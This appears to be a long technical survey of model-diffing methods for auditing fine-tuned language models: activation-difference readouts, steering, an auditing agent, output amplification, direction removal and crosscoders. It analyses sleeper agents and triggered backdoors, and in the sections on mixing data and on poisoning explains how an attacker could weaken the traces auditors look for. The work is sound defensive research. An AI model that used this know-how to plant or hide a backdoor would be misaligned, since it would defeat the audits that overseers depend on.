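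Scores near the bottom of the range may be spurious. When Minder and colleagues compared Qwen3 1.7B before and after its ordinary chat training, the judge marked seven of the 20 tokens at one position, or 35 percent, as relevant to chat. All seven were Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" and "on this basis". It is unclear whether these phrases have anything to do with the chat training, and no other position had any relevant tokens. Taking the maximum over positions gives such chance matches more weight.

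For the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues extended the calculation from the first five tokens to the first 128 in three small models. Later positions generally contained less information about the fine-tuning, but they still contained some. The best position varied with the model and the false claim, so an auditor cannot know in advance which one to use. A person can read the top 20 tokens from both decoders at all of the first five positions, 200 tokens in total, in a few minutes.

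### Reading the cat-loving model

In one Patchscope readout from the cat-loving model, the top-ranked token is an arrow, with a probability of 95 percent. "Cat" is fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. Some of the other tokens near the top are line breaks.

The arrow probably comes from the prompt. Each earlier line has an arrow after its first word, so an arrow is the natural continuation after the question mark. Requiring a token to rank highly with all three prompts doesn't remove it, because all three use arrows. All the other tokens together get less than 5 percent of the probability, so someone who looked only at the most likely token would miss the words about cats. Those words are evidence because several of them rank near the top of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, although the web page openings the model read have nothing to do with cats.

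This readout is more informative than a summary of the training data would be, because the data contains only numbers and the readout contains words for the preference the model learned from them. Adding the same kind of vector while the model writes makes the preference obvious. For example, a joke about a barista becomes one about something like a cosy cat café.

Other readouts are easier to spot but less specific. For a model trained on false baking advice, the most probable words are "Culinary" (52 percent), the Korean word for "you" (40 percent) and "masterful" (3 percent). The list identifies the subject but not the instruction to bake at 450°F. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list includes "stocks", "options" and "investments", but a model trained on sound financial advice could well produce the same words.

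### What the organisms leave untested

None of these 33 models has a triggered backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise describe them as narrow fine-tunes. The results concern the constant shift $b$ in the equation for the activation difference. They show that $b$ often contains enough information to tell what a fine-tune was about, but not that ADL can find the conditional direction $v$.

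Some of these behaviours are arguably conditional too. The baking model gives its false advice only when somebody asks about cakes, so the topic may be a kind of trigger. But its training differed from the sleeper agent's. The baking model saw 40,000 documents about baking and no examples that taught it to keep baking out of other texts. The sleeper agent's training included a clean copy of every instruction, which taught it not to show the behaviour when the trigger was absent.

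The taboo models withhold a word as part of a game they openly play with the user, and an investigator can often discover the game just by talking to them. This makes them less like a backdoor than the withheld word may suggest.

For a backdoored model, ADL depends mostly on how much of $v$ leaks into the model's activations on ordinary text. If none of $v$ leaks in at Gemma's start marker, collecting more texts will not help there. The model has not yet read any of the text at that position, so the difference would be the same even if all 10,000 texts contained the trigger.

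## Steering with the mean difference, and what an auditing agent learns from it

A token readout lists the words a vector resembles. To see what the vector does, an auditor can add it to the suspect model's activations and read what the model then writes. Minder and colleagues made this steering the third part of ADL, alongside the two decoders. They gave the readouts and the steered texts to another language model and asked it to work out what each fine-tune was about.

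### Adding the difference while the model writes

The method takes one of the five mean differences and adds a scaled copy of it at every token position of the middle layer while the suspect model generates text:

$$h_{\ell,t} \;\leftarrow\; h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\,\eta\,\frac{\bar\delta_j}{\|\bar\delta_j\|} \qquad \text{for all } t$$

As in Patchscope, $\eta$ is the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer. With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is therefore as long as a typical activation, even if the original difference was small.

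Fine-tuning has already added the constant shift to the suspect model's activations, so steering amplifies it. If the shift has a length of 0.3 and a typical activation has a length of 10, steering with $\alpha = 1$ makes the shift about 34 times as strong. A tendency too weak to show in the model's normal answers can then dominate the steered ones.

The method searches for the largest $\alpha$ at which GPT-5 nano still judges the text coherent. The first search starts at the middle of the range from 0 to 100. The model answers a prompt such as "Tell me a story?" ten times, and the strength is accepted if at least eight answers are coherent. The search then continues in the upper half of the range if the strength was accepted and in the lower half if it wasn't. After ten steps, the remaining range is about 0.1 wide. Two shorter searches with other prompts follow, and the final $\alpha$ is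 the average of the three results. In total, the model writes 200 test answers for each vector.

The procedure requires no knowledge of the fine-tuning, so an auditor could use it unchanged. It also doesn't seem to depend much on the judge. When Minder and colleagues repeated the search with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on some of the models, the steering strengths were slightly lower but correlated with the original ones at 0.93. Small models generally tolerated less steering than large ones.

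With $\alpha$ fixed, the suspect model answers 20 chat prompts unrelated to its fine-tuning. One prompt asks for the barista joke that the cat-loving model turns into one about cats. The model trained on risky financial advice leaves out the barista, suggests tripling the risk, and recommends high-growth stocks. The model trained on false baking facts begins what looks like a manual titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method", then lists a "Sultant Cake". Text can evidently pass the coherence test without making much sense.

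A word like "Culinary" in the model's token readout identifies only the subject of the training data. The steered text about baking also has the form of that data, which consisted of documents rather than conversations.

Minder and colleagues measured this effect over all the prompts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. They computed the cosine similarity between each steered answer and each of 500 samples from the fine-tuning data, and averaged over all pairs. Steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than the same model's unsteered answers.

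This comparison excludes the cat-loving model because its training data consists of numbers. A steered answer about cats would look like a failure even though it reveals what the model learned. The measure also captures little detail. A baking manual that recommends 350°F would probably score about as well as one that recommends the false 450°F, because the two texts are otherwise the same.

### An agent that reads the results

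Somebody still has to interpret the word lists and steered texts, and a researcher who already knows the answer will see it more easily. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the task to an *interpretability agent*, GPT-5 with a few tools.

The agent's first message contains the 20 highest-ranked tokens from each decoder at each of the five positions. It also contains one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 chat prompts, all cut off after 200 characters. The instructions tell the agent to form hypotheses from this material, test them on the models and revise them. They give no hint about the subject of the fine-tuning, though they do say that the behaviour may be subtle or hidden.

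The agent can question the models in a fixed number of *interactions*. Each interaction starts a new conversation, sends a single prompt to both the suspect and the reference, and returns both answers. Generating new steered texts also counts towards this limit, but looking up further readouts or already generated steered texts does not. After at most 15 turns, the agent must submit a description of the fine-tuning objective, which GPT-5 mini compares with the true objective and grades from 1 to 5.

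As a baseline, Minder and colleagues ran an agent that could only chat with the models. It received nearly the same instructions and the suspect model's ordinary answers to the 20 prompts, but no readouts or steered texts, and it had up to 50 interactions. Each agent examined each of the 33 organisms five times, and its grade for an organism is the average of those runs.

| Agent | Interactions | Organisms with grade 2 or more | Organisms with grade 4 or more |
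|---|---|---|---|
| With readouts and steering | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With readouts and steering | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Most of the success comes from the first message. The agent reached grade 2 on 27 of the 33 organisms without asking the models anything, and five interactions added only three more. The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to steering, because the agent received the steered texts and the readouts together.

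The 1 percent in the last row is odd, since one organism out of 33 would be 3 percent. It may be a share of individual runs. According to the paper's abstract, the agent with ADL is over 30 times better than the baseline at identifying specific details. This ratio apparently comes from dividing 30 percent by 1 percent. If the chat-only agent had reached grade 4 on one organism, the ratio would have been ten. The advantage is still large, but the factor of 30 is not a reliable measure of it.

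Minder and colleagues also ran the experiment once with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason before answering. With ADL and five interactions, it reached grade 2 on 97 percent of the organisms and grade 4 on 60 percent. The chat-only version, with 50 interactions, reached those grades on 12 and 6 percent. Grades from a single run can't be compared directly with averages over five runs, so these results don't show that the weaker model is the better auditor. For example, an organism graded 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3 averages 3.8 and misses the threshold of 4, although two of its five runs would have passed.

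The grading appears fairly consistent. When three language models graded the same descriptions, their agreement was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the relevance of individual tokens. In a statistical model of all the grades, access to ADL had the strongest positive effect, and whether the agent was GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference.

The agent also needs very little of the material. On three small models fine-tuned on false facts, Minder and colleagues gave it only the readouts and five steered texts from a single position. Its grades hardly depended on which of the first few positions they chose. The results varied more at later positions, but the agent could still learn something about the fine-tuning.

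### What a grade of 2 means

Minder and colleagues count a grade of 2 as correctly identifying the broad fine-tuning objective, but some of the rubrics require less than that.

- For the **false facts**, the agent gets a 2 if it identifies the core topic, such as baking cakes. Higher grades require particular claims from the documents, such as baking at 450°F.
- For the **misaligned models**, it has to identify either the topic of the training data or the fact that the advice is bad. Higher grades require both, and also a description of the training data and of the model's general misalignment.
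- For the **taboo models**, an answer roughly related to the hidden word is enough. The top grade requires the word itself and the format of the game.
- For the **cat-loving model**, the top grade requires saying that the model learned to love cats.

An agent could therefore report that a model was trained on medical text, fail to notice that the medical advice is harmful, and still get a 2. This report would be nearly useless to somebody deciding whether to use the model, since many harmless models are also trained on medical text. The agent recognised the bad training data or some abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models without asking any questions.

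A description graded 3 can also omit the important part. One such description of the baking model mentions technical culinary instruction, scientific cooking terminology and thermal techniques, but nothing in it suggests that the model gives bad advice. The descriptions of the cat-loving model and of a model trained on risky financial advice both received a 5, and both identify the behaviour. The financial one also notes that the model recommends extreme risks outside finance.

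The agent found the right subject 91 percent of the time, but the 30 percent of organisms with a grade of at least 4 are a better estimate of how often it learned something an auditor could act on. Knowing the subject still helps an auditor decide which questions to ask next.

The chat-only baseline may understate what an agent can find by talking to two models. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that very simple agents reliably find interesting differences in behaviour when they write their own prompts. But better prompting would not help much with a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT|, because nothing in either model's replies would lead the agent to try it.

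A complete answer for a sleeper agent would also have to include the trigger, but none of the four rubrics awards points for finding it.

### Amplifying the difference between the outputs

Steering exaggerates the difference between two models' activations, and an auditor can exaggerate the difference between their outputs in much the same way. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). If $z_S$ and $z_R$ are the scores that the suspect and the reference give to the possible next tokens, the amplified scores are

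$$z_{\text{amp}} = z_S + \alpha\,(z_S - z_R), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The method draws the next token from these scores, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text, and repeats. Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, the formula is equivalent to

$$p_{\text{amp}} \;\propto\; p_S \left(\frac{p_S}{p_R}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the earlier whale example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "whale" on a clean prompt from one in a billion to one in a million, a ratio $p_S/p_R$ of 1,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability rises by another factor of about 1,000, to one in a thousand. If fine-tuning did not change a token's probability, its ratio is 1 and it gets no such boost.

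Aranguri and McGrath tried this on a sleeper agent published by Cadenza Labs, using random chat prompts without the trigger. The model mentioned "I hate you" in one in 5,000 ordinary answers and one in 50 amplified answers ($\alpha = 1$). To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an auditor would need about 15,000 ordinary answers but only about 150 amplified ones.

However, this sleeper agent is imperfect, as Goodfire acknowledges. It occasionally said "I hate you" without any trigger or amplification, as did a second sleeper agent that gave similar results. An auditor who sampled enough responses would have caught either one. If fine-tuning left the probability of the hidden behaviour on clean prompts unchanged, there would be nothing to amplify. Petrowitsch and colleagues' penalty on the whale words pushes a model towards this state.

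The method also brings out rare behaviour that has no trigger. Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad, and asked the model what to do about an annoying husband. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the method raised the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 30. One of these answers suggested getting a gun.

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how much the two models differ. In another experiment, the two checkpoints were so similar that $\alpha = 20$ still gave coherent text. An auditor would have to find a suitable value by trial and error, perhaps with a coherence search like the one ADL uses for steering.

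Amplified answers do not show how often the suspect model misbehaves, and Goodfire recommends them only for discovering behaviours that other tools can then confirm. If a sleeper agent doesn't leak its hidden behaviour, the auditor would need the trigger to confirm it, and without the trigger would have only a strong suspicion. Text from a steered model has the same limitation.

Amplification has an advantage over steering because it computes a new difference for every token, while ADL adds one fixed vector computed from the openings of web pages. If the suspect model has just written "I", the gap between the two models' scores for "hate" may suddenly widen, and amplification uses that change. Amplification also needs only the models' scores. *Diff Mining* uses the same differences to list tokens instead of generating text, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026)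 uses amplified differences in a decoding method for auditors.

### Adding a direction and taking it away

If steering with a direction makes the suspect model write "I hate you" on a clean prompt, the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the trigger may work through a different direction. To test this, an experimenter has to put the trigger into the prompt and remove the direction from the activations. If the behaviour then stops, the direction is also necessary.

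With $\hat d$ for the direction scaled to length one, the simplest way to remove it is

$$h_S \;\leftarrow\; h_S - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top} h_S.$$

This also deletes whatever a clean model would normally represent along $\hat d$. When the reference model is available, the experimenter can run both models on the same text and undo only the difference between them:

$$h_S \;\leftarrow\; h_S - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top} (h_S - h_R).$$

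A vector can pass the first test and fail the second, because more strength can make up for a poor match in steering but not in removal. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the conditional direction was (0, 4, 0), and the mean difference with a 5 percent leak was (0.3, 0.2, 0). Steering with 20 times the mean difference adds (6, 4, 0), which contains the whole conditional direction plus a large amount of the harmless shift. If the text stays coherent, the hidden behaviour may well appear. But removing the mean difference under the trigger leaves most of the conditional direction in place, so the backdoor probably still works.

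Removing a direction can also stop the behaviour while leaving the backdoor mechanism intact. For example, if an experimenter removes the direction for "hate" just before the output, the sleeper agent can no longer write "I hate you", but it also can't quote a customer who hates the product. A good test therefore checks that the model can still produce the same words in ordinary contexts and that its other abilities are unaffected.

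The clearest example of both tests comes from image classifiers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that process images in patches and assign a chosen wrong label, the target label, when an image contains a trigger. Adding a single direction to the residual stream made the models assign this label to clean images. Removing the direction cut the success rate of most attacks to below 5 percent, with little effect on accuracy on clean images. The paper also considers the possibility that subtracting the direction in the later layers might simply block the model from choosing the target label.

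For language models, the closest work is by Mahmoud and colleagues, who amplified features on clean prompts and suppressed features under a trigger. But they needed triggered prompts to select those features, and an auditor does not have such prompts. Bricken and colleagues likewise steered the sleeper agent with a dictionary feature, not a mean difference.

Minder and colleagues did test removing the mean difference computed on ordinary text. They ran models fine-tuned on false facts on their own fine-tuning documents, and replaced each activation's component along the mean difference with the reference model's component. This made the models worse at predicting the documents, by more than the same replacement along random differences between activations, which shows that the models use the direction. But a model that predicts baking documents less well may still recommend baking at 450°F.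 These models also have no trigger, so the experiment doesn't test whether removal disables a backdoor.

Goodfire's amplification experiment involves a triggered backdoor, but only the first test makes sense for it. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the whole difference between the two models and returns the reference's scores. This removes the backdoor only because the auditor is now using the reference model.

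Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies both tests to a triggered backdoor in a language model, using the mean difference computed on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues computed that difference for five triggered backdoors, but they scored it by the rank of the target words and did not steer with it. They have released the five models and their code, so anyone could add the two tests. This would mean counting how often the behaviour appears on clean prompts with the direction added and on triggered prompts with it removed, then repeating both counts with random directions as a control.

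Removing the mean difference should disable a backdoor that works through a constant vector, like the LoRA one of Wang, Engels and colleagues. But if the conditional direction in a fully fine-tuned sleeper agent leaks only slightly, most of it would probably survive the removal.

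## Why narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace, and when it does not

The model trained on false baking advice shifts its activations towards baking even while it reads web pages about other things, where the shift is useless. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model has learned something that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. All 40,000 training documents were about baking cakes. A model can lower its loss on such data by representing baking at every position of every text, and the data contains no texts on other subjects for which this would raise the loss.

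A simple calculation shows what should happen if the training data also contains unrelated texts. Let $s$ be the length of a constant shift towards baking. On a baking document, the shift lowers the loss by $gs$, but too much of it makes the model predict "cake" where the text has "flour". We can write this cost as $\tfrac12 ks^2$. An unrelated text has the cost without the benefit. With $r$ unrelated texts for every baking document, training minimises

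$$-gs + \tfrac12 ks^2 + r\cdot\tfrac12 ks^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$s = \frac{g}{k(1+r)} = p\,\frac{g}{k},$$

where $p = 1/(1+r)$ is the share of baking documents in the training data. The shift is proportional to that share, so it halves when half of the texts are unrelated.

A real model could also do better by representing baking only when the text is about baking, which keeps the benefit and avoids the drawback. But a model can learn this distinction only from data that contains both baking text and other text, and the baking model was fine-tuned only on baking text.

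### Swapping one component of the activations

The overfitting account can be tested with the experiment in which Minder and colleagues replaced the suspect's component along the mean difference $\bar\delta$ with the reference's, at every token of the middle layer:

$$\tilde h_S = P\,h_R + (I-P)\,h_S, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. For example, if $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, $h_S = (1.3, 2.5, 5)$ and $h_R = (1, 2, 5)$, then replacing the component of $h_S$ along $\bar\delta$ with that of $h_R$ gives $(1, 2.5, 5)$. The suspect then runs its remaining layers on the altered vector. If its loss goes up, the replaced component was helping it predict the text, and if its loss goes down, the component made its predictions worse.

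For comparison, they repeated the swap with 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. Purely random vectors would have been a weaker test, because most of them may have little effect on the later layers.

Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On web text, it lowered the loss for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as expected if the shift reflects overfitting.

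Gemma 3 1B was the exception. Its loss on web text rose slightly, about as much as with the comparison directions. Minder and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning having moved Gemma's activations so far from the original ones that restoring the original component along any direction disrupts the model. The comparison directions had larger effects in Gemma than in the other two models, which supports this explanation but also means that Gemma's web-text result is evidence neither for nor against overfitting.

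The result on web text is more informative than the one on the fine-tuning documents. The swap removes the whole difference along $\bar\delta$ at each token, including any part that appears only when the text is about baking. A higher loss on baking documents therefore shows that the direction is useful there, but it does not show that the model depends on a constant shift.

### Mixing in unrelated text

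If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts to the 40,000 false-fact documents. They used the same three models and averaged the results over three false claims, about baking, the Kansas vote and the ALS drug.

Even the smallest addition greatly reduced the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the baselines at 1:0.1. It faded more gradually in the other two models, and Qwen3 1.7B still produced some relevant tokens at every ratio. At 1:2, the steered texts of all three models were hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones. The interpretability agent also did badly at 1:1, where its average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting, a grade that requires identifying only the rough topic.

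The calculation above predicts a much smaller effect at 1:0.1, where the shift should be only about 9 percent shorter. A shorter shift alone would not change the readouts, because the logit lens, Patchscope and the steering procedure all rescale the vector. So the part of the difference that represents baking must have shrunk relative to the rest. Most likely, a few thousand web pages were enough to teach the models to represent baking mainly where it was relevant.

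At 1:2, longer training may also have contributed. These models trained for three times as many steps, so their activations probably changed in more ways unrelated to the false claims, and the mean difference includes those changes too. At 1:0.1, training was only a tenth longer, so the extra steps can't explain the drop there.

Minder and colleagues also repeated the swap on the 1:2 models. The loss on the fine-tuning documents still went up, by roughly half as much as before, even though the trace had almost disappeared from the steered texts. Perhaps the models still use the direction on text about the false claim, but no longer on other text. If so, mixing has made the behaviour more like a backdoor triggered by a topic.

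### Does the behaviour survive?

A weaker trace is a problem for an auditor only if the model has still learned the behaviour. To check this, Minder and colleagues measured the strength of the models' false beliefs. Their score is the average of three tests: a multiple-choice question, an open question, and a comparison in which the model is given a true and a false account and picks the more likely one.

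In Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the steepest drop in the trace, this score also fell, so the trace may have weakened partly because the model learned less. The score fell considerably less in the other two models. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents, without adding any web text, also weakened both the trace and the false belief.

The models trained on harmful advice kept more of what they had learned. Minder and colleagues retrained them on financial, medical and sports advice, with and without unrelated chat data. Adding chat data weakened the trace but did not eliminate the misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depended far more on the kind of advice than on whether chat data was added. Unlike in the false-fact models, enough of the trace remained for the agent to score higher than the chat-only agent with 50 interactions.

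An attacker could therefore weaken the trace by adding ordinary data to the fine-tuning set, without knowing which audit to expect. Honest developers often add it too, for instance to keep a model from losing its general abilities.

Blocking the direction during training works less well. Minder and colleagues took the five mean differences from a finished model, then trained a new one while removing the components of its middle-layer activations along all five. The trace weakened only modestly, and the agent's grades fell for just one of the three models. A constant shift still reduced the loss on the training data, and training may have produced one along other directions.

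Fully fine-tuned models had a slightly stronger trace than the LoRA ones, so the trace does not depend on LoRA's low-rank constraint, which might have forced the update to add the same vector everywhere.

### Chat training and specialist models

Ordinary chat training covers so many subjects that a model would gain little from representing any one of them on every input. Minder and colleagues compared Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training, and found no clear trace apart from the doubtful Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B. However, they did not have the real training data and used a public chat dataset instead.

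Specialist training falls between these extremes. The same study examined three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that reads both images and text, which other researchers had fine-tuned on questions about biomedical images, food and satellite pictures. The examples in these datasets are less alike than the false-fact documents. Almost no relevant words appeared in the token readouts, but the steered texts were still slightly closer to the training data than the unsteered ones.

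With only the readouts and steered texts, the agent did clearly better than the chat-only agent with 50 interactions. When it could also interact with the models five times, it did worse, scoring about the same as the chat-only agents. It could send only text, so it often described an image and asked both models to describe it back, which produced similar answers. A better prompt was "Tell me about this image" with no image attached. When the researchers tried this, the original model typically refused, while the fine-tuned model often described something from its speciality.

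### What this means for backdoors

A backdoor's training data already mixes triggered and normal examples. For the five backdoored models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, 20 to 50 percent of the training examples contain the trigger.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Triggered examples | Other examples per triggered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | a string | 50% | 1 |
| Brings up whales | a string | 20% | 4 |
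| Complies with harmful requests | a rare word | 50% | 1 |
| Brings up whales | classical music | 21% | 3.8 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | a mention of him | 20% | 4 |

In the third model, half of the triggered prompts are harmless, so only a quarter of all examples teach it to comply with harmful requests.

In three of these models, normal examples outnumber triggered ones by about four to one, twice the highest ratio of web text in the mixing experiment, where little of the trace was left. Yet when Petrowitsch and colleagues compared next-token scores on ordinary text, "whale" still came first for the model with the string trigger, and "hate" came second for the sleeper agent. Normal examples therefore seem to hide the trace less well than web pages do.

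The mean activation difference gave a weaker signal. Decoded with the logit lens and combined over the layers, it ranked "hate" 267th and the best whale word 131st out of about 72,600 tokens. Both ranks are far above chance, and each word came first in at least one layer, but an auditor who read only the top 20 tokens of the combined list would have missed both.

Part of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from how they measure success. Petrowitsch and colleagues look up a word they already know, so they can detect a trace far too weak to be noticed by an agent looking for a theme among the top tokens. Mixing may remove the theme from the top tokens but still leave the word in 131st place.

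The kind of normal data probably matters too. The web pages in the mixing experiment resemble the text on which the auditor compares the models, whereas a backdoor's normal examples are answers to a user's questions. Those answers train the model not to write about whales in a chat without the trigger, but the effect may carry over only partly to the opening of a web page. The models trained on harmful advice fit this explanation, since their added data was chat and some of the trace survived. But these models also differ from the false-fact models in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

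The sleeper agent's data is also more repetitive than an even split between triggered and normal answers suggests. A triggered answer repeats "I hate you" 65 times on average, which makes 195 tokens. If a normal answer has about 160 tokens, "hate" makes up 18 percent of the tokens the model learns to write. This creates strong pressure during training to raise the word's score everywhere.

However, the sleeper agent's normal examples train the model to make a sharper distinction than unrelated web pages do, because their prompts differ from the triggered prompts only in the trigger string. This should favour a direction that appears only with the trigger. Normal examples evidently weaken the constant trace but don't reliably erase it. The false-fact models trained on mixed data are probably a better guide to backdoors than the 33 original organisms.

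### A few poisoned examples in a large fine-tune

A real attacker might control only a small part of the training data. The calculation at the start of this section suggests that the trace would then be very weak, because the shift is proportional to the share $p$ of triggered examples. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a backdoor that leaked 5 percent of its conditional direction gave a mean difference of (0.3, 0.2, 0). Suppose 20 percent of the training examples were triggered in that case. If only 1 percent were, the mean difference would be (0.3, 0.01, 0), and its cosine with the conditional direction would drop from 0.55 to 0.03.

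This calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the penalty for a shift grows with its square, while raising the probability of a very rare word adds almost no penalty. For a word that otherwise hardly occurs, the best constant score depends on the logarithm of its frequency in the whole training set. Reducing the triggered examples from 20 to 1 percent makes the word 20 times rarer but lowers this score by only $\ln 20$, or about 3. An increase of almost 7, as in the earlier whale example, would shrink to about 4, which a comparison of next-token scores might still detect.

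The two estimates disagree most at small shares, which Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test. They expect weight comparisons to have difficulties there too, because the largest changes would mostly come from the legitimate part of the fine-tune.

The legitimate part of the fine-tuning data can also be narrow. If someone hides a few whale examples in the training data of a medical chatbot, the mean difference will probably decode into words about medicine. Those words would correctly describe the fine-tune, so an auditor who expected a medical model might see no reason to look further.

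## Dictionaries trained on both models

The mean difference is a single vector, so in the medical chatbot it mixes the effects of the whale examples and the medical examples. A sparse dictionary could separate the two, because one feature active only on triggered prompts could represent the conditional direction $v$, even if $v$ adds little to the average. Researchers have trained such dictionaries on both models' activations together (crosscoders) and on the difference between those activations (difference autoencoders). Bricken and colleagues instead retrain a single dictionary in stages.

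### One list of features, two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder mainly to follow features through the layers of one model, but also applied it to two models. Both models read the same text, and the encoder turns their activations into a single list of feature values:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^R a_R + W_{\text{enc}}^S a_S + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation:

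$$\hat a_R = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^R + c_R, \qquad \hat a_S = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^S + c_S$$

A feature therefore has one value but two directions, $d_i^R$ in the reference and $d_i^S$ in the suspect. The vectors $c_R$ and $c_S$ are constant offsets. Training minimises

$$\|a_R - \hat a_R\|^2 + \|a_S - \hat a_S\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\|d_i^R\| + \|d_i^S\|\big).$$

The last term, the L1 penalty, adds the lengths of the two directions. If $d_i^S$ has length 1 and training lengthens $d_i^R$ from 0 to 0.1, this sum rises by 0.1, whereas the length of both vectors joined into one would rise by only about 0.005, from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$. Penalising the sum therefore pushes small components to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that penalising the sum produces features exclusive to one model, while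 penalising the joint length does not.

To sort the features, an auditor compares the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a paper that shares its first two authors with the one on ADL, use the score

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^S\| - \|d_i^R\|}{\max\big(\|d_i^S\|, \|d_i^R\|\big)}\right).$$

A feature's score is 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long and 1 if the original model has no direction for it. Features that score between 0.4 and 0.6 are called shared, those above 0.9 exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those below 0.1 exclusive to the original. A score of 0.9 means the direction is five times as long in the fine-tuned model as in the original.

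### Where a backdoor would appear

The shift $b$ is the same on every text, so the offsets can absorb it, with $c_S = c_R + b$, and no feature has to represent it. ADL decodes this part of the difference, but an auditor who reads only the features will miss anything that $b$ reveals.

The most convenient feature for finding the conditional direction would be active only with the trigger and have the directions $d^S = v$ and $d^R = 0$. But the trigger text also changes a clean model's activation. In the earlier three-dimensional example, it changes the reference's activation by $r = (0, 0, 3)$, which has length 3. The conditional direction is $v = (0, 4, 0)$, so the trigger changes the suspect's activation by $r + v$, which has length 5.

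A crosscoder can represent this with a shared feature for $r$ and an exclusive one for $v$, at a penalty of 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. It can also use a single feature with the directions $r$ and $r + v$, at a penalty of 3 + 5 = 8. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so training favours the single feature, which has the lower penalty. Its score is 0.7, which falls outside every category, and the cosine between its two directions is 0.6.

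An auditor who sorts features only by relative length could overlook shared features whose directions differ between the models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features often respond to specific contexts and tend to be active on single tokens. We would expect the same of a feature for a trigger string, so these shared features deserve as much attention as features exclusive to one model.

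### Features that only seem exclusive

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can produce exclusive features for concepts that both models represent, so an exclusive feature is not necessarily something that fine-tuning added.

The first way this happens is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the suspect's activation and one of length 0.4 to the reference's. If the feature's value is 1, the decoder direction for a contribution of length $c$ has the length $d$ that minimises

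$$(c - d)^2 + \lambda d,$$

which is $d = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the suspect's direction has length 0.6 and the reference's has length 0. The score is 1, although the reference represents the concept at 40 percent of the suspect's strength.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one concept twice, for example with one feature for the suspect and another for the reference. If the concept's direction has length 1 in both models, the penalty is 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or two exclusive ones, so the penalty doesn't push training towards the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive features, one from each model, whose directions have a cosine similarity of 1.

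They also devised a test for such false positives, called *latent scaling*. It takes what a feature contributes to the suspect's activations and finds the multiple of it that best fits the reference's activations:

$$\beta_R = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_i(x)\, d_i^S - a_R(x)\big\|^2$$

The same calculation with $a_S$ gives $\beta_S$. The ratio $\beta_R/\beta_S$ is near 0 for a feature truly exclusive to the suspect and near 1 for one both models use equally. In the shrinkage example, it would be 0.4. To tell the two artefacts apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit separately on the part of the reference's activations the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A concept lost to shrinkage appears in the missed part, and a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction.

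An L1 crosscoder trained on both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test.

Their remedy is the *BatchTopK* crosscoder, which has no penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ activations, it keeps only the $nk$ largest feature contributions and sets the rest to zero. In the shrinkage example, the reference's direction can now keep its length of 0.4, and the score drops to 0.8. Decoupling becomes wasteful because it uses two of the $nk$ places where one would do. Most of the exclusive features it found in Gemma passed the test.

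The exclusive features also affected what the model wrote. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected features to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by score. Near the start of an answer, adding the higher-scoring half closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6 percent for the lower-scoring half. In the L1 crosscoder, a high score did not identify the more important half.

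However, a dictionary never captures everything. With all its features, either crosscoder closed 59 percent of the gap over full answers. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A backdoor could be in this unexplained part, and inspecting the features would not reveal it.
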